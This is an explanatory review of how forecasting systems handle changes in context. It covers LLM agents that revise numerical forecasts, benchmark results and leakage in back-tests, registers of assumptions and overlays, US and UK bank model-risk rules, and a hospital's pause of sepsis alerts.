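Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, describe an agent built at the travel company Trip.com. It revises a forecast in five steps:

1. A numerical model makes a baseline forecast from past values.
2. The language model looks up holidays, sales from the same period in earlier years, and notes on its own past revisions.
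3. For each event, it writes a proposal with the dates, direction, size, evidence and a confidence level. Two strong pieces of evidence that agree give a confidence of 0.9, and a user's instruction alone gives 0.3. If the baseline already allows for the event, the agent should propose no change.
4. A program checks the proposal and then multiplies, shifts, caps or replaces the forecast values for those dates.
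5. When the outcomes arrive, the agent compares them with both forecasts and stores the lesson.

The agent works on a table with columns for the date, the actual value, the baseline and the final forecast, and it can edit only the final forecast. The program rejects edits outside the forecast period and may reject repeated ones. These checks don't limit the size of an edit, so a cautious company would want to add a cap.

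*GIFT-Eval-CTX* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) supports using a numerical model for the baseline forecast. On 10,000 difficult cases, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol, given only past values, had an error 5% lower than that of repeating the last season, while the best numerical model's error was 22% lower. When asked for longer forecasts, GPT-5.6 Sol also produced the right number of values only about 40% of the time. An agent that edited a numerical model's forecast always did.

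### What revisions gain

Liao and colleagues tested their agent on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. The baseline came from TimesFM, a numerical model trained on many other series. They also compared the agent with Prophet, a statistical model that includes holidays. The table shows mean absolute errors for a 126-day forecast made at the end of 2025, in arbitrary units because the company rescaled its data. The row for other days is calculated from the rest.

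| Period | Days | Prophet | TimesFM baseline | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Year | 3 | 241 | 304 | 28 |
| Spring Festival | 9 | 509 | 743 | 89 |
| Qingming | 3 | 199 | 324 | 169 |
| Labour Day | 5 | 188 | 516 | 59 |
| Other days | 106 | 153 | 204 | 205 |
| All days | 126 | 183 | 260 | 186 |

The revisions greatly improved the holiday forecasts and left the other days almost unchanged. Prophet was more accurate than the agent on those other days, so their overall errors were about the same.

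In a separate 23-day forecast made at the start of February, the baseline for the Spring Festival was 842 to 1,449 sales a day. The agent found that daily sales during the previous year's festival had been between 347 and 523, and replaced the baseline with those values day by day. This reduced the average error during the festival from 857 to 102. A fixed rule that copied the previous year's sales, aligned to the lunar calendar, might have done as well as the language model, but the researchers did not test such a rule.

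*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) separates the direction of a revision from its size. GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, first labels the effect of each input at each time step on a five-point scale from strongly downward to strongly upward. It then converts the labels into an amount to add to the baseline. Once the outcome is known, the model generates four alternative sets of labels. The program finds the set that leads to the best correction and, if that correction beats the baseline, stores the set as an example for later forecasts.

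The tests used hourly electricity prices in five markets, Austrian electricity demand, and daily sales at ten Rossmann shops. Chronos-2, another pretrained numerical model, produced the baseline forecasts from past values alone. Revision reduced the mean squared error by 6 to 29% and the mean absolute error by 2 to 15%.

However, Chronos-2 can also use the extra inputs directly. When it did, its mean squared error was 15.9 for Nordic electricity prices, compared with 19.7 for JudgeCast, and 73 for German prices, compared with 159. JudgeCast did better in both markets when the researchers shifted one input by 12 hours, as a faulty data feed might. It also did better on three other tasks where the extra inputs made Chronos-2 less accurate.

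In one example, JudgeCast revised a 24-hour price forecast for part of the US market. It retrieved examples from earlier weekends and lowered the forecast because most of them indicated that local demand would push daytime prices below the baseline. Over hours 9 to 16, its mean squared error was 1.4, compared with 39.6 for MemCast, a rival system. The researchers chose those hours because the two forecasts differed most then, so the gap is not typical.

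JudgeCast's context consists of columns of numbers, such as demand forecasts and promotion dates. *CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a wider range of context. Its 25 datasets come with weather, calendars, events, background knowledge and similar past cases, and an agent decides what to look up and when to revise its forecast. The paper's own agent, which uses the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had an average scaled error of 0.83, compared with 0.90 for the best rival agent and 0.99 for the best method that didn't use a language model.

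One of the agent's tasks was to forecast a week of calls to New York's 311 line, which takes requests for city services, from 28 days of data. The initial forecast combined numerical models and did not fit the agent's reading of recent demand. The agent looked up the calendar and the weather and examined the past data. It found that the overall level of calls was stable, that weekdays differed from weekends, and that calls were only weakly linked to rain. It therefore raised Monday's figure, kept the weekly average close to its recent level and made no correction for rain. The revised forecast was more accurate.

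The weekly pattern was already present in the 28 days of data, so this revision relied little on outside news. The agent was also given the actual weather in New York as its "forecast", an advantage no deployed system has.

### Finding the right documents

An earlier benchmark, *Context is Key* (2024), set out the basic task of forecasting from numbers and text together. According to *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), the benchmark has 71 hand-designed tasks that nobody can forecast accurately without the text. The 2025 paper proposes four better ways of prompting a language model for this kind of forecasting.

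Early attempts to use text were disappointing. *Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (2024) reports that adding relevant descriptions improved forecasts only slightly, and that in one case the language model interpreted a description of a trend as its opposite. By 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could use such information well. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, a correct structured description of the future reduced its error by 41%.

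These benchmarks give the model the relevant information. *Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) instead hides it among more than 10,000 documents, which makes the task closer to the retailer's. For each of 279 forecasts, some documents contain the relevant facts and others are misleading. A misleading document may describe the right kind of event in the wrong place or period, or contain claims about the past that the data contradict.

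The table shows results for three of the five search agents tested. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, turned the agents' findings into forecasts, either alone or with the forecasting tools of Salesforce's MoiraiAgent. Lower error scores are better.

| Source of context | Error, Gemini alone | Error, MoiraiAgent | Relevant facts found | Misleading documents avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
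| None | 0.341 | 0.357 | – | – |
| Correct text supplied | 0.253 | 0.228 | – | – |
| Codex | 0.336 | 0.322 | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| OpenDR | 0.566 | 0.421 | 4.3% | 23.9% |
| Bench2Future | 0.649 | 0.539 | 3.3% | 22.7% |

The correct text improved the forecasts considerably, but only Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found enough of it to help, and the improvement was slight. With Bench2Future, Gemini's forecast error was 90% higher than with no context. On a subset of tasks, removing the misleading material from Codex's findings recovered about half of the possible improvement.

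Codex had the most trouble finding facts about the future. On 80 expert-written tasks, it found 26% of the facts that explained past data but only 16% of those about the forecast period, such as planned maintenance and announced policy changes.

Tang and colleagues measured the harm from false and outdated documents under artificial conditions. A language model wrote the documents, and many were designed to mislead, so ordinary news might cause fewer errors. But Tang and colleagues expect real use to be harder, because sources on the open web conflict and their origins can be uncertain. Either way, their results cast doubt on Liu and colleagues' view that experts and increasingly capable language models can handle this part of the work.

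### Right event, wrong size

The end of a subsidy causes a lasting change in the level of sales, the kind of change that language models handled best in GIFT-Eval-CTX. Describing such changes to GPT-5.6 Sol reduced its error on those cases by two thirds.

But each description included the timing and size of the change, which the researchers had calculated from the actual outcome. The test therefore measures how well a language model applies a change it is given, not how well it estimates one. Some models had difficulty even with this, and Claude Opus 4.8 matched all the stated sizes in only 41% of cases, compared with 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

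Trip.com's agent estimated the size of events from the same holidays a year earlier, and JudgeCast learned to estimate it from past outcomes. Neither source is available for an unprecedented event. It is reasonable to expect language models to misjudge the size of such events, since economists do too, but none of these experiments measures by how much.

### Revisions that damage a good baseline

Language models, like people, can also make a good forecast worse. When Kwon and colleagues removed JudgeCast's stored examples, its revisions raised the mean squared error for Austrian electricity demand 16% above the baseline. Another version stored the original decisions if they had improved the forecast, without searching for better alternatives, and its error for the Rossmann shops was 59% above the baseline.

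The full method beat the baseline on all seven datasets, but not on every forecast. It sometimes adjusted a baseline forecast that was already accurate, because similar past days had needed a correction and nothing in the data showed that this day was different.

In CastWorld, agents that revised their first forecast usually improved it, but they sometimes submitted a later version that was worse than the first. When agents could keep looking things up after their first forecast, the average error rose for one of the three language models tested.

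Trip.com's system stores lessons from its past forecasting mistakes, but their effect has been tested little. Liao and colleagues compared forecasts with and without the lessons for only two weeks. The lessons raised the average error from 172 to 176 in one week and lowered it from 93 to 60 in the other.

### Back-tests in which the outcome is already known

Researchers usually test a forecasting method on past data, a procedure called a *back-test*. Withholding data from after the forecast date is enough for a numerical model, but a language model's training text may already describe the outcome. For example, a model trained on news from 2026 and asked to forecast US electric-vehicle sales as if it were July 2025 may "predict" the collapse after the tax credit ended because its training text included reports of it. Researchers call this *leakage*, and it can make a system look far better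 than it will be in use.

CastWorld hides the outcomes during the test, but this does not remove them from the language model's memory. Tang and colleagues changed names and dates to make remembered facts harder to use, but acknowledge that a model might still recognise a series by its shape. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on another forecasting agent, uses one benchmark whose data all date from after September 2025. The paper excludes newer language models because their training data overlapped with the test period. A back-test that avoids leakage in this way may therefore provide little evidence about the newest systems.

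The Trip.com results are probably the least affected by leakage of the three, since they come from a company's own sales data for 2026. JudgeCast's main data end between 2015 and 2019, years before GPT-5 mini existed. Two other systems that used GPT-5 mini to forecast the same electricity prices did much worse than the numerical baseline, so the model had probably not memorised the prices. It might still have learned in training that they were unusually high in a particular winter. Leakage is a clear risk, but how much it contributed to these results is unknown.

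### What forecasting tournaments test

Open tournaments avoid leakage by using questions about events that have not happened yet. Tang and colleagues mention ForecastBench and Prophet Arena, where AI systems answer such questions with the help of web searches. Most of the questions are about which of several outcomes will occur, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill, rather than about a series of numbers.

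A system that does well in such a tournament can judge how likely events are. This would help the heat-pump retailer before the law passes. If the system gives the bill a 60% chance, and sales will be 700 with the law and 1,000 without it, expected sales are

0.6 × 700 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 820

The tournament tests only the 60% probability of the event, so the estimate of 700 for its effect has to come from another source. After parliament has voted, the event is no longer in doubt, and most of what remains to be estimated is the size of its effect.

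In forecasting tournaments, the organisers write the questions. A retailer's system has to identify which events matter, such as legislation on household energy that affects heat-pump sales, and check whether the baseline forecast already accounts for them. A high tournament score is therefore weak evidence that a system can improve weekly sales forecasts.

### Information that nobody writes down

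An agent can retrieve only what someone has recorded. If a competitor quietly stops matching the retailer's discounts, the agent can detect this only if a salesperson writes a note about it or the competitor posts its prices online.

The experiments cannot measure this limit because they supply all the context as text or data. Support for it comes from examples like this one and from evidence that doctors and sales staff have information their models lack. The limit may shrink as companies record more of their meetings and messages, though staff may say less when they know a program will read the records.

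### The heat-pump law

The law that ends the subsidy is a much easier case, because it was public for nine weeks before the retailer issued its first wrong forecast. Suppose an agent searches for relevant news once a week. If each search had a 16% chance of finding the law, like Codex's success rate for facts about the future, nine independent searches would find it 79% of the time. But the searches are not independent, because an agent that never looks at energy policy will miss the law every week.

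Once the agent has found the law, it has to check whether the baseline already accounts for it. The baseline does not, because it is still 1,000. The agent then has to estimate how much the law will reduce sales. It cannot copy last year's sales, as Trip.com's agent did, because the subsidy was in force then too. If it finds the earlier subsidy cut, it can use that to estimate a fall of 240 and lower the forecasts from week 1 onwards to 760.

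| What the agent does | Forecast for weeks 1 to 5 | Actual weekly sales | Total error over five weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the law | 1,000 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Finds the law and estimates a fall of 240 | 760 | 700 | 300 |
| Believes a false report that the subsidy will end | 760 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The correction in the second row removes 80% of the error, which no monitor could have done in time. The agent has to reduce this correction once the low sales figures reach the baseline, or it will count them twice.

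The last row shows the error from acting on a false report. Leaving aside normal variation in sales, the revision reduces error by 240 units a week if the report is true and increases it by 240 if the report is false. If errors in both directions cost the same, the retailer should revise the forecast only if the report is more likely to be true than false. If the report is about a law, the agent or an employee can check it by reading the official text.

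## Organisational practices that bring context to the model

Several of the heat-pump retailer's staff can know weeks ahead that the subsidy will end, but none of them runs the forecasting model. For the news to reach the analysts in time, the retailer has to settle in advance who reports which changes, who decides how to respond, and what the options are.

### Three dimensions of context

The review by Leest and colleagues covers peer-reviewed studies published between 2009 and 2024. It describes each piece of context by three dimensions: system, aspect and representation.

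The *system* is whatever the information describes. It may be part of the natural system, which includes the quantities in the model, hidden influences on them, and outside factors such as weather or regulation. Or it may be part of the technical system, which includes the data pipeline, the running model, and the application that turns forecasts into decisions.

The *aspect* is the kind of information. A state is a current condition, such as a delayed data feed. A structure is a grouping or a connection, such as which inputs affect which others. A property is how the data should look, either normally or after an expected event. The *representation* is the recorded form of the information, which can be formal (numbers, probability distributions and logical rules) or informal (diagrams and written notes).

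The heat-pump retailer could classify its own information like this:

| Information | System | Aspect | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subsidy ends in week 1, and sales will probably fall | Natural | Property (expected event) | Written note |
| This week's price of gas | Natural | State | Number |
| Discounts affect what buyers pay, which affects sales | Natural | Structure | Diagram |
| Prices must include sales tax | Technical (pipeline) | Property | Logical rule |
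| Staff changed 12 orders by hand last week | Technical (application) | State | Number |

Leest and colleagues found 20 combinations that each appeared in at least three studies. Formal representations appeared in 78 of the 94 studies and informal ones in 26. Only six studies used written scenarios of possible events, which would be the most natural form for a warning about a new law. In research on drift detection, these scenarios were used only for documentation and for sharing knowledge among staff. The counts cover published research, and companies may rely on written notes much more than researchers do.

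Leest and colleagues show how the parts work together by returning to their invented online shop, which sends discount offers to customers it expects to lose. In one week, the number of offers rises by 22%, and the marketing department asks the machine-learning team why. The team cannot yet check the predictions, because the shop does not learn which customers have left until a month later. But the team notices that recorded customer activity has fallen.

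The team works through its notes. The age mix of customers has not changed, and there were no public holidays. A business analyst had warned of a competitor's campaign, but the team would expect a campaign to affect some groups more than others, and activity has fallen in all of them. The team then traces the activity figures back through the pipeline and finds a message in the company chat. A software update now records the length of each visit in a new column and leaves the old column empty for about 35% of events. The pipeline discards visits with no recorded length. When the team reruns the system on data saved before the update, activity and offers return to normal.

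That rerun does not rule out a competitor's campaign that started in the same week as the update, because data from before the update would look normal in either case. Recalculating current activity from the new column would separate the two causes. Still, the team would not have known about the column without the chat message, which it found quickly because it had already arranged for a program to forward such announcements.

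### A register of assumptions

Some studies in the review gathered possible events from experts and listed them in a table with their triggers, the inputs affected and the likely consequences. Leest and colleagues describe this as a playbook for diagnosing failures. A *register of assumptions* also records who would hear of each change first and who decides what to do.

An analyst can find entries for the register by looking for conditions that never varied in the training data, such as the subsidy, and by asking staff in each department what would make last year's sales a poor guide to next year's. Old forecast errors are another source. The retailer's register might look like this:

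| Assumed constant | Who would learn first | Outside indicator | Who decides | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state pays 1,500 per heat pump | Buyers and legal staff | Bills in parliament | Head of planning | Apply an overlay from the date of the change |
| The competitor matches every discount | Shop staff | Competitor's prices, checked weekly | Head of sales | Forecast promotions by hand, then re-estimate the price effect |
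| The manufacturer fills every order | Purchasing manager | Delivery times | Purchasing manager | Cap the sales forecast and forecast demand separately |
| The price column includes sales tax | Software engineers | Notes on software updates | Lead analyst | Convert the column and keep the model |
| Gas heating costs about as much as before | Sales staff | Gas price announcements | Head of planning | Plan for several gas prices |
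| Installers are available within a month | Service manager | Waiting time for installation | Head of planning | Move expected sales to later weeks |

The last two columns prevent delay. If shop staff notice that the competitor has stopped matching discounts but nobody has the authority to change the forecast, reporting it achieves nothing. Each role also needs a deputy, because a law may pass while the person responsible is on holiday.

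How often the retailer reviews the register depends on how much notice it gets of changes. Parliament passed the law nine weeks before the retailer issued its first wrong forecast. If the retailer reviews the register every four weeks, at least two reviews fall in that time. If it reviews the register every 13 weeks, there is about a 31% chance that no review falls in that time. The competitor's new owner gives no notice, so shop staff need a way to report the change the same day.

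A register can contain only what someone has thought of. The retailer's staff might not think to list a newspaper story about noisy heat pumps, for example. If the register is long, staff also stop checking the indicators that never change. The retailer could rank the entries by how many heat pumps it would over-order or under-order before the problem showed up in sales figures, and check the highest-ranked entries most often.

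### Calendars, meetings and independent challenge

An *event calendar* lists known future events and their expected effects. Twenty-one of the studies reviewed by Leest and colleagues used information about how data behave during or after an expected event, such as how quickly the change happens, how long it lasts and whether it recurs.

Besides the end of the subsidy in week 1, the retailer's calendar should list the rush before the deadline and the slump after it, with the expected dates and sales for each. Analysts can then recognise the rush as temporary and exclude both periods from the data they use to estimate the new level of sales. The calendar should also show whether the model already allows for the event, so that nobody counts its effect twice.

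Calendars can also reduce false alarms. Some of the studies suppress alarms for recurring changes that are known to be harmless, but this can hide a harmful change that happens at the same time. If the retailer ignored all low sales in weeks 1 to 8 because it expected a slump to 550 a week, it would miss a competitor opening in week 3. It would do better to keep the monitor running and compare sales with the expected 550.

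Regular meetings keep the register and the calendar current. Analysts can review the entries with sales, purchasing and legal staff, then ask what changes are missing. As with individual adjustments, they should ask only for information the model lacks. Sales staff may know about a competitor's plans, and legal staff can explain what counts as meeting a deadline, which was unclear at first for the US electric-vehicle tax credit.

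The people who build a model or depend on its results may not want to hear that its assumptions have failed. Bank supervisors therefore recommend independent review. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, calls this *effective challenge*. Effective challenge requires reviewers with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get it changed.

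Analysts need influence as well as expertise, which is easy to overlook. According to employees, Zillow's pricing analysts had the expertise to see that the company was overpaying for houses but lacked the influence to stop it.

*Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, adds that reviewers should take no part in developing the model and have no stake in its approval. A bank can give them separate managers and incentives. The heat-pump retailer is too small for a review department, but it could ask someone in finance whose pay does not depend on sales to review the model.

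### Choosing a response

Once someone reports a change, the retailer has to decide what to do with the model. The right choice depends on the cause, how long the change will last and how much data there is from the new conditions.

| Response | When it suits | Example from the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model | The model already handles the change | A cold spell within the range of past winters |
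| Repair the data | The world is the same but the data have changed meaning | An update removes sales tax from the price column |
| Adjust the model | One part of the formula is wrong and the analyst can estimate the correction | Lower the constant by 300 after several weeks of low sales |
| Apply an overlay | The change is known but there is little data, or it is temporary | Subtract 240 from every forecast from week 1 |
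| Plan by scenarios | It is unclear whether the change will happen | Parliament has not yet voted |
| Retrain | The change will last and there is enough new data | Refit after the slump has ended |
| Suspend the model | A simpler method would do less harm | Use recent sales until the model is repaired |

*An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* recommends that data scientists who suspect a shift investigate whether the new population differs from the training population, and consider retraining. Its example is the new diagnosis codes that hospitals introduced during the pandemic, which made models trained on older codes less accurate. Investigating first is sensible, but comparing populations would not reveal the end of the heat-pump subsidy, so the investigation has to include people who know what has happened outside the data.

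Scenario planning means working out the consequences of each possible outcome separately. Suppose there is a 60% chance that parliament will end the subsidy, and the retailer has to place its orders before the vote. Weekly sales will be 700 if the subsidy ends and 1,000 if it continues. Each unsold heat pump costs 100 to store, and each missed sale loses 400 in profit.

| Weekly order | Cost if the law passes | Cost if the law fails | Expected cost |
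|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0 | 120,000 | 48,000 |
| 820 | 12,000 | 72,000 | 36,000 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 18,000 |

Expected sales are 820, but neither outcome would produce that number, and ordering 820 costs twice as much as ordering 1,000. The retailer should order 1,000 even though the law will probably pass, because running out costs more than having stock left over. It could do better if the manufacturer let it cancel 300 heat pumps after the vote. If that right cost 20 per heat pump, the retailer would pay 6,000 a week whatever parliament decided.

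Suspending a model makes sense only if a better forecast is available. Once sales figures from weeks without the subsidy arrive, using the latest one as the forecast gives a typical error of about 113, compared with 310 for the uncorrected model. The model is more accurate in normal times, so the retailer should return to it once an analyst has corrected it.

### When retraining harms

Retraining fits a model to recent data, which makes forecasts worse if recent conditions are about to end. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 1,000 a week unless someone changes it. The state's subsidy fund runs out, and sales fall to 700 a week in weeks 1 to 8. In week 9 the state refills the fund, and sales return to 1,000.

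The sales figure for week 8 arrives at the end of week 9. If the retailer then refits the model to the eight low weeks, the first forecast to change is week 13's. The new forecast is 700, but by then sales are back to 1,000. If the retailer collects eight weeks of normal figures before refitting again, it under-forecasts by 300 a week until week 20.

The table compares this with an overlay of −240, the estimate from the earlier subsidy cut. The overlay rows assume that staff learned before the end of week −3 that the fund would run out.

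| Response | Total error, weeks 1–8 | Total error, weeks 9–20 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model unchanged | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Retrain on weeks 1–8 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Overlay, removed on time | 480 | 0 | 480 |
| Overlay, not removed | 480 | 2,880 | 3,360 |

Retraining doubles the total error. A forgotten overlay is also worse than doing nothing, because it loses its entire advantage in the first eight weeks after the subsidy returns.

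Retraining too early can do harm even when the change is permanent. Eight weeks of sales are enough to estimate the new average with a standard error of about 28 heat pumps. But if the retailer refits the whole model to those eight weeks, the estimated effect of a price cut of 100 has a standard error of about 10, half the size of the effect, so the next forecast for a promotion could be badly wrong.

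The retailer can avoid this by keeping its old data and adding a column for the subsidy, which is 1 in the old weeks and 0 in the new ones. Because this column now varies, the model can estimate the subsidy's effect, mainly from the new weeks, while still using all the years of data to estimate the effect of price. If the state later restores the subsidy, an analyst can set the column back to 1 and the forecast returns to about 1,000. This assumes that the subsidy changed only the level of sales. If buyers also became more sensitive to price when it ended, the retailer needs new data to estimate that change too.

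### Sizing, recording and ending an overlay

Banks applied many overlays to their models' forecasts of loan losses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Accounting rules in many countries require a bank to set money aside for expected losses before borrowers stop paying. The models that estimate these losses rely on past relationships, such as how many more borrowers defaulted when unemployment rose.

In 2020, governments supported wages and businesses, and many lenders let borrowers postpone payments. A model fitted to earlier recessions could forecast too many defaults because it did not include the effect of this support. It could also forecast too few, because a borrower on a payment holiday has no missed payments on record, however bad their finances are. The later rise in inflation and interest rates was also a challenge for models fitted to years when both were low.

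Consider an invented bank that has lent $500 million to restaurants in loans of equal size. Its model expects 2% of them to default, and the bank loses 40% of a loan when that happens. The expected loss is

$500 million × 2% × 40% = $4 million

Many of the restaurants are on payment holidays. Credit officers examine the accounts of 200 restaurants chosen at random and judge that ten of them, or 5%, will default once support ends. At that rate the expected loss is $10 million, so the bank applies an overlay of $6 million.

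That figure is very uncertain. In a sample of 200, chance alone could easily make the share 3 percentage points too high or too low, so the overlay could be anywhere between zero and $12 million. The credit officers may also be consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic. The bank should record the range and the method with the figure so that a reviewer can challenge them.

| Item | Entry in the bank's record |
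|---|---|
| Reason | Payment holidays hide borrowers who cannot pay |
| Loans covered | Restaurants, $500 million |
| Size and method | $6 million, from a sample of 200 accounts; range zero to $12 million |
| Approval | Head of credit risk, after independent review |
| Next review | End of the month |
| Reduce when | The model's own estimate starts to rise |
| Remove when | The data include six months of payments since the holidays ended |

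When the payment holidays end, missed payments start to reach the model. Suppose its estimate rises to 3.5%, for an expected loss of $7 million. The overlay should then shrink to $3 million. If the bank leaves the overlay at $6 million, it sets aside a total of $13 million, $3 million more than its own best estimate. The bank can avoid this by setting a target for the total and recalculating the overlay each month as the target minus the model's estimate. The credit officers also have to update the target as they learn more.

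Managers may set an overlay for reasons unrelated to expected losses. A large overlay in a profitable year leaves a reserve that the bank can release in a bad year to make its profits look steadier, while a small one raises this year's profit. Someone who gains nothing from the result should therefore review the overlay. The bank should also keep the model's original forecast so that it can score the overlay once the actual losses are known.

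Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* gives similar advice on overlays for credit losses in the UK. The accounting and consulting firm recommends that each overlay have a documented rationale, sign-off and a defined trigger for reducing or removing it. It considers these controls essential under the UK rules but says they are rarely in place. Grant Thornton sells advice on these rules, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the missing trigger is a plausible weakness because banks add overlays in an emergency, when they are not thinking about how to end them.

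### The US and UK rules for banks

In April 2026, the US guidance SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. SR 26-2 defines ongoing monitoring as evaluating whether a model performs as expected given possible changes in a bank's products, activities and clients, in the relevance of its data, or in market conditions, so monitoring covers context as well as statistics. If a model no longer performs as expected, the bank may need to apply an overlay, adjust the model or redevelop it.

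The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also recommend that banks consider risks across several models, for example when the models rely on the same assumption. A single register of all its models would help a bank do this, because it could then review every model affected by a new law. The agencies recognise that business managers can provide useful context and may question a model when its results are unexpected. But the guidance's passage on monitoring does not specify who should watch for market changes, or how a bank should size an overlay and decide when to end it.

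The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. If a bank uses a language-model agent to revise a statistical model's forecasts, the guidance covers the statistical model but not the agent, for which the bank has to rely on its own risk management. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, the agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. The guidance's definition of a model also leaves out simple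 arithmetic in spreadsheets, so an overlay that subtracts a fixed amount would probably not count as a model in its own right.

The UK rules give more attention to such corrections, under the name *post-model adjustments*. Under one of the five principles, banks should have policies for what to do when a model underperforms, and procedures for independent review of post-model adjustments. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to meet the principles and to put a senior manager in charge of the overall framework. Banks must also assess themselves against the principles at least once a year.

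| | US (SR 26-2) | UK (SS1/23) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | April 2026 | May 2024 |
| Main scope | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks allowed to use their own models to calculate capital requirements |
| Status | No enforceable standards | The supervisor expects banks to meet the principles |
| Underperforming models | Overlays, adjustment or redevelopment may be needed | Banks need policies, and independent review of adjustments |
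| Generative AI | Excluded | No general exclusion by technology |

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) applies the principles to all models that inform business decisions, regardless of technology.

In an earlier, more detailed draft of the UK rules, the Prudential Regulation Authority (2022) proposed that banks set a maximum tolerance for how far a model's performance could fall short. If performance fell beyond set thresholds, the bank would recalibrate or redevelop the model, and in the meantime it could use alternative models, closer review and more frequent monitoring. Any exception allowing a bank to keep using a model would be temporary and subject to adjustments, and would need senior management's support.

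After consulting the industry, the Prudential Regulation Authority changed its proposal to acknowledge adjustments as an important risk management tool, allow for proportionality and make the rules on escalation less prescriptive (*PS6/23*). This flexibility makes sense because a threshold that suits a mortgage model may be useless for a fraud model, but it also leaves each bank to decide when an overlay has lasted too long.

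### A hospital switches off its sepsis alerts

Sometimes the best response is to pause a model. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient between three and four weeks earlier, and nurses had reported too many alerts.

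In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined whether the number of alerts had really risen. They calculated the model's scores at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, and lined up the data by the week of the first COVID-19 case.

| Weeks since the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
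|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the nurses' reports matched a real increase in alerts.

The share of patients with alerts rose partly because cancelled operations left the hospitals with sicker patients on average. If none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%. Extra alerts accounted for the rest of the rise, to 21%. The patients who triggered them may have been at risk of sepsis, or the model may have misclassified COVID-19 as sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so their data do not show which explanation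 is correct.

The hospital could act without settling this question. Even correct alerts can disrupt care when staff have no time to respond, and Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections, whereas COVID-19 is caused by a virus. The hospital also had less to lose by acting than it would have had with a more accurate model. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, not far above chance, in a test on Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019.

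A simple monitor of the share of patients with an alert might have helped the nurses. One week after the first case, that share was already higher than in any of the previous nine weeks, while the total number of alerts did not look unusual until a week later. This pattern is easier to see in hindsight and in data from 24 hospitals than it would have been at one hospital at the time. The monitor also could not have shown whether staff still had time to respond, which the nurses knew.

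Similarly, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond to alerts and need a way to anticipate and deal with surges. A hospital could decide in advance who may switch off an alert and how many alerts would justify it. While the alerts are off, it could keep calculating the scores without showing them to staff, and compare them with later diagnoses to decide when to switch the alerts back on.

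The effect of the pause on patients is unknown, because Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not compare deaths or treatment at Michigan with those at hospitals that left the alerts on.

### Unclear responsibilities and untested practices

Many organisations have not decided who should act when a monitor finds a problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), draws on three workshops held in 2025 with experts from government agencies, companies and universities, and on a review of 87 papers.

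One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. Others asked who should do the monitoring and who was responsible for fixing problems. They also disagreed or were unsure about how often to re-evaluate a system and whether a schedule or an event should prompt the re-evaluation. Participants wanted a performance baseline for each system and a threshold that would trigger a review or a correction. One warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident.

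With a register of assumptions, the heat-pump retailer could answer several of these questions, because the register records who decides and what happens next. But Rao and colleagues focus mainly on generative AI and leave out the monitoring of broader economic trends. When workshop participants complained about a changing policy landscape, they meant the difficulty of keeping AI systems compliant, not laws that change the outcome a model forecasts. The workshops also show which problems experts mention, but not how common those problems are.

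Very little controlled evidence shows that any of these practices improves forecasts. Leest and colleagues call for empirical evaluation of their framework, and their online shop example is invented. The US agencies base their guidance on supervisory experience and feedback from banks. The evidence on judgemental adjustments is much better, but it concerns how people use information they already have rather than how to get it to them.

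It is hard to test whether registers help, partly because context shifts are rare. Suppose a company has 200 forecasting models and introduces registers for a random half of them. Each model has a 10% chance of a serious context shift in any year, so there are about 20 shifts a year. If registers raised the share of shifts that staff report in time from 30% to 60%, the company would need about 84 shifts to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level. That would take more than four years, and longer if a single law affected many models at once.

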